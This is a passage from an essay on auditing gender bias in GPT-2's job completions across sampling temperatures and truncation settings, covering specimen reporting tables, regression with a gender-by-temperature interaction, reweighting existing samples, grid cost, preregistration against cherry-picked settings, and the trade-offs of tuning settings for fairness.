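A chart in *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models* shows sensitivity compactly. It plots the gap between men and women at T = 1, with a bar for the gap's range across five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. If the bar crosses zero, the gap changes sign between some of those temperatures, although this may be due to chance if the gap is small.

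Confidence intervals show a different kind of uncertainty from the range across settings. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three models the same questions in multiple-choice, rating-scale and free-text formats, and found that changing the format could reverse rankings. They calculated 95% intervals for the bias scores by resampling the questions, but they generated all the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the intervals can't show how much the scores depend on temperature. A chart for the job test could include both the confidence interval at each setting and the range across settings.

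### A specimen report

The published GPT-2 results fill very little of such a report.

| Setting | Title loss | Top-five share, women minus men | Unique titles, women minus men | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| T = 1, k = 50 | 10.6% (all prompts with "man" or "woman") | +17 points (15 to 19) | missing | over 90% of "software engineer" from "man", over 90% of "prostitute" from "woman", no intervals |
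| T = 1, k = 10 | missing | missing (published shares are impossible) | −21, no interval | missing |
| T = 0.7, k = 50 | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Greedy decoding | none | 0 | 0 | missing (jobs not named) |
| Other eight settings | missing | missing | missing | missing |

The second row uses the main results, because the numbers for the same settings in the appendix contradict one another.

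The report could say that women's jobs were more concentrated than men's at T = 1 and k = 50, but not whether this holds at the other 11 sampling settings. It is also unknown whether the difference in content changes with the settings, because figures on content have been published for only one.

If the audit's public data include the original completions, anyone could count the unique titles at the default settings and add intervals for individual jobs. Filling in the reference row and the row for T = 0.7 requires generating new completions.

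### Temperature in a regression

An auditor testing a dozen settings may prefer to fit one statistical model instead of comparing the settings separately. Gadhia and colleagues did this for OLMo 3. They included temperature as a covariate, so their regression estimated its effect alongside those of occupation and training stage. For stories whose prompt stated the person's gender, the regression estimated one gender effect for each training stage, shared across all four temperatures.

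For the job test, a regression can let the effect of gender change with temperature:

log-odds of "teacher" = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × x + b₃ × woman × x

Here "woman" is 1 for titles from the "woman" prompt and 0 for titles from the "man" prompt, and x is 1/T. The effect of gender at a given temperature is b₁ + b₃x. Without the last term, the interaction, the effect would be b₁ at every temperature. Using 1/T makes more sense than T because the log-odds between two one-token jobs are proportional to 1/T.

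The invented four-job lists show what can go wrong without the interaction. "Teacher" makes up 25% of the women's list and 20% of the men's at T = 1, but 5.8% and 8.2% at T = 0.25. The table shows approximate results for 1,000 titles per prompt at each temperature.

| Data in the regression | Odds of "teacher", women divided by men | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 only | 1.33 | 1.08 to 1.65 |
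| T = 0.25 only | 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Both, no interaction | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The difference between women and men is statistically significant at each temperature, but in opposite directions. The combined regression shows no significant effect of gender, so a reader would wrongly conclude that "teacher" is a neutral job at both temperatures.

Even with the interaction, the regression assumes that the effect is linear in 1/T. A line through these two results puts the change of sign at about T = 0.43, whereas the exact formula puts it at about 0.36. If the grid has only a few temperatures, estimating a separate gender effect at each one is safer.

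Averaging also hides the variation in the published counts. Across the nine settings in the 2021 appendix, women have between 29 fewer and 27 more unique titles than men, but the average is only 1.4 more. Leaving out the unreliable default row changes the average to 1.1 fewer.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST uses generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate how much results vary between test questions. In a test of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. An auditor could use it to separate the effect of the job prompt's wording from the effect of the settings, but would have to try many wordings, because a single pair of prompts isn't enough.

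### What would a full grid cost?

Computing time is not a good reason to test only one setting. Das and Balke needed four to five hours on one graphics card to test a single range of settings, such as eight temperatures at a fixed p, for one model and one set of ten prompts. Eight temperatures required 12,000 completions of 50 tokens, or 600,000 tokens. The grid for the job test needs about 27,000 completions of around 12 tokens, which is roughly half as many tokens, and the small GPT-2 has less than a sixth as many parameters as the GPT-2 they used.

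Cost can be an obstacle with a large commercial model, since five values each of T, k and p already give 125 combinations. Akyürek and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything and advise researchers to choose a plausible and representative subset for their application. For GPT-2, even three combinations would help: T = 1 without truncation, T = 1 with k = 50, and T = 0.7 with k = 50. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the cut-off, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the lower temperature.

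#### Reusing completions

An auditor can also estimate the results at a new setting from completions already drawn at T = 1 without truncation, by weighting each completion by its probability at the new setting divided by its original probability. In the four-job example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "nurse" for women from 0.50 to 0.72, so each "nurse" in the sample counts 1.45 times, while each "cook" counts 0.29 times. The weighted shares match those expected at T = 0.5, but 1,000 weighted completions are only as precise as about 820 new ones. At T = 0.25, they are only as precise as about 570.

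For top-k, the weight is zero if any token in the completion was not among the k most likely tokens at its step. The method doesn't work in reverse, because a sample drawn with k = 50 contains no information about the titles that the cut-off removed.

Precision falls with every additional token. If each token reduced it as much as in the T = 0.5 example, 1,000 completions of 12 tokens would be only as precise as about 94 new ones. The auditor can avoid most of this loss by counting only the first job in each completion and ignoring the tokens after it when calculating the weight. For a two-token title, 1,000 completions would be as precise as about 670 new ones. The program must save the necessary probabilities while generating the text, or run the model on the completions again later.

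### Preventing a convenient choice of settings

Testing 12 settings gives an auditor 12 chances to find a convenient result. Even if there were no real gap at any setting, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve 95% intervals would exclude zero. Someone who wanted to show bias could publish only that setting, and a developer who wanted to show fairness could publish only the one with the smallest gap.

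Preregistration makes this harder. Before generating any text, the auditor publishes the grid, the measures, the number of titles and the rule for a change of sign, and later reports every row. The International Network considers preregistration best practice and asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded. It also tells them to tune settings on test items that are not used for the final results. In the job test, the auditor could tune settings with "had a job as" and save "works as a" for the final run.

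A preregistered grid of settings can still make a model look less biased than it is. For example, an auditor who registered only temperatures between 1 and 1.5 would miss the larger odds ratios between jobs at lower temperatures. Including the software's defaults and the deployed product's settings reduces this risk, because other people can check what those are.

### Should users tune the settings for fairness?

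Dhamala and colleagues point out that default settings are not always the fairest and suggest considering fairness when choosing settings. This is attractive because changing a setting is much easier than retraining a model. Das and Balke looked for the best compromise by dividing the average quality rating at each setting by the average of its toxicity and negative-sentiment scores. With top-k sampling, GPT-2 scored best at a temperature of 0.6. But people rated only ten completions per setting, all from prompts about Black people, and the formula doesn't include the gap between groups.

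Choosing a setting because it has a small gap between two groups can mean choosing one that produces more negative text about both. When Dhamala and colleagues raised p in GPT-Neo, the gap in negative regard between texts about Christians and atheists fell from 23.4 percentage points to 10.6. But the share of negative texts rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists.

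The same can happen with jobs. In the four-job example, setting k to 2 narrowed the gap slightly but raised "nurse" from half of the women's jobs to two-thirds. Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement. An audit should therefore report the figures for women and men beside the gap, and count a setting as an improvement only if women's jobs become less concentrated. It should also report title loss, because a high temperature can make the list look more varied while filling many completions with words that aren't jobs.

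The smallest gap and the least negative text can also occur at different temperatures, as Dhamala and colleagues found for men and women in GPT-2. Which setting is fairer depends on whether equal treatment matters more than reducing hostile text, and an auditor can't settle that by measuring.
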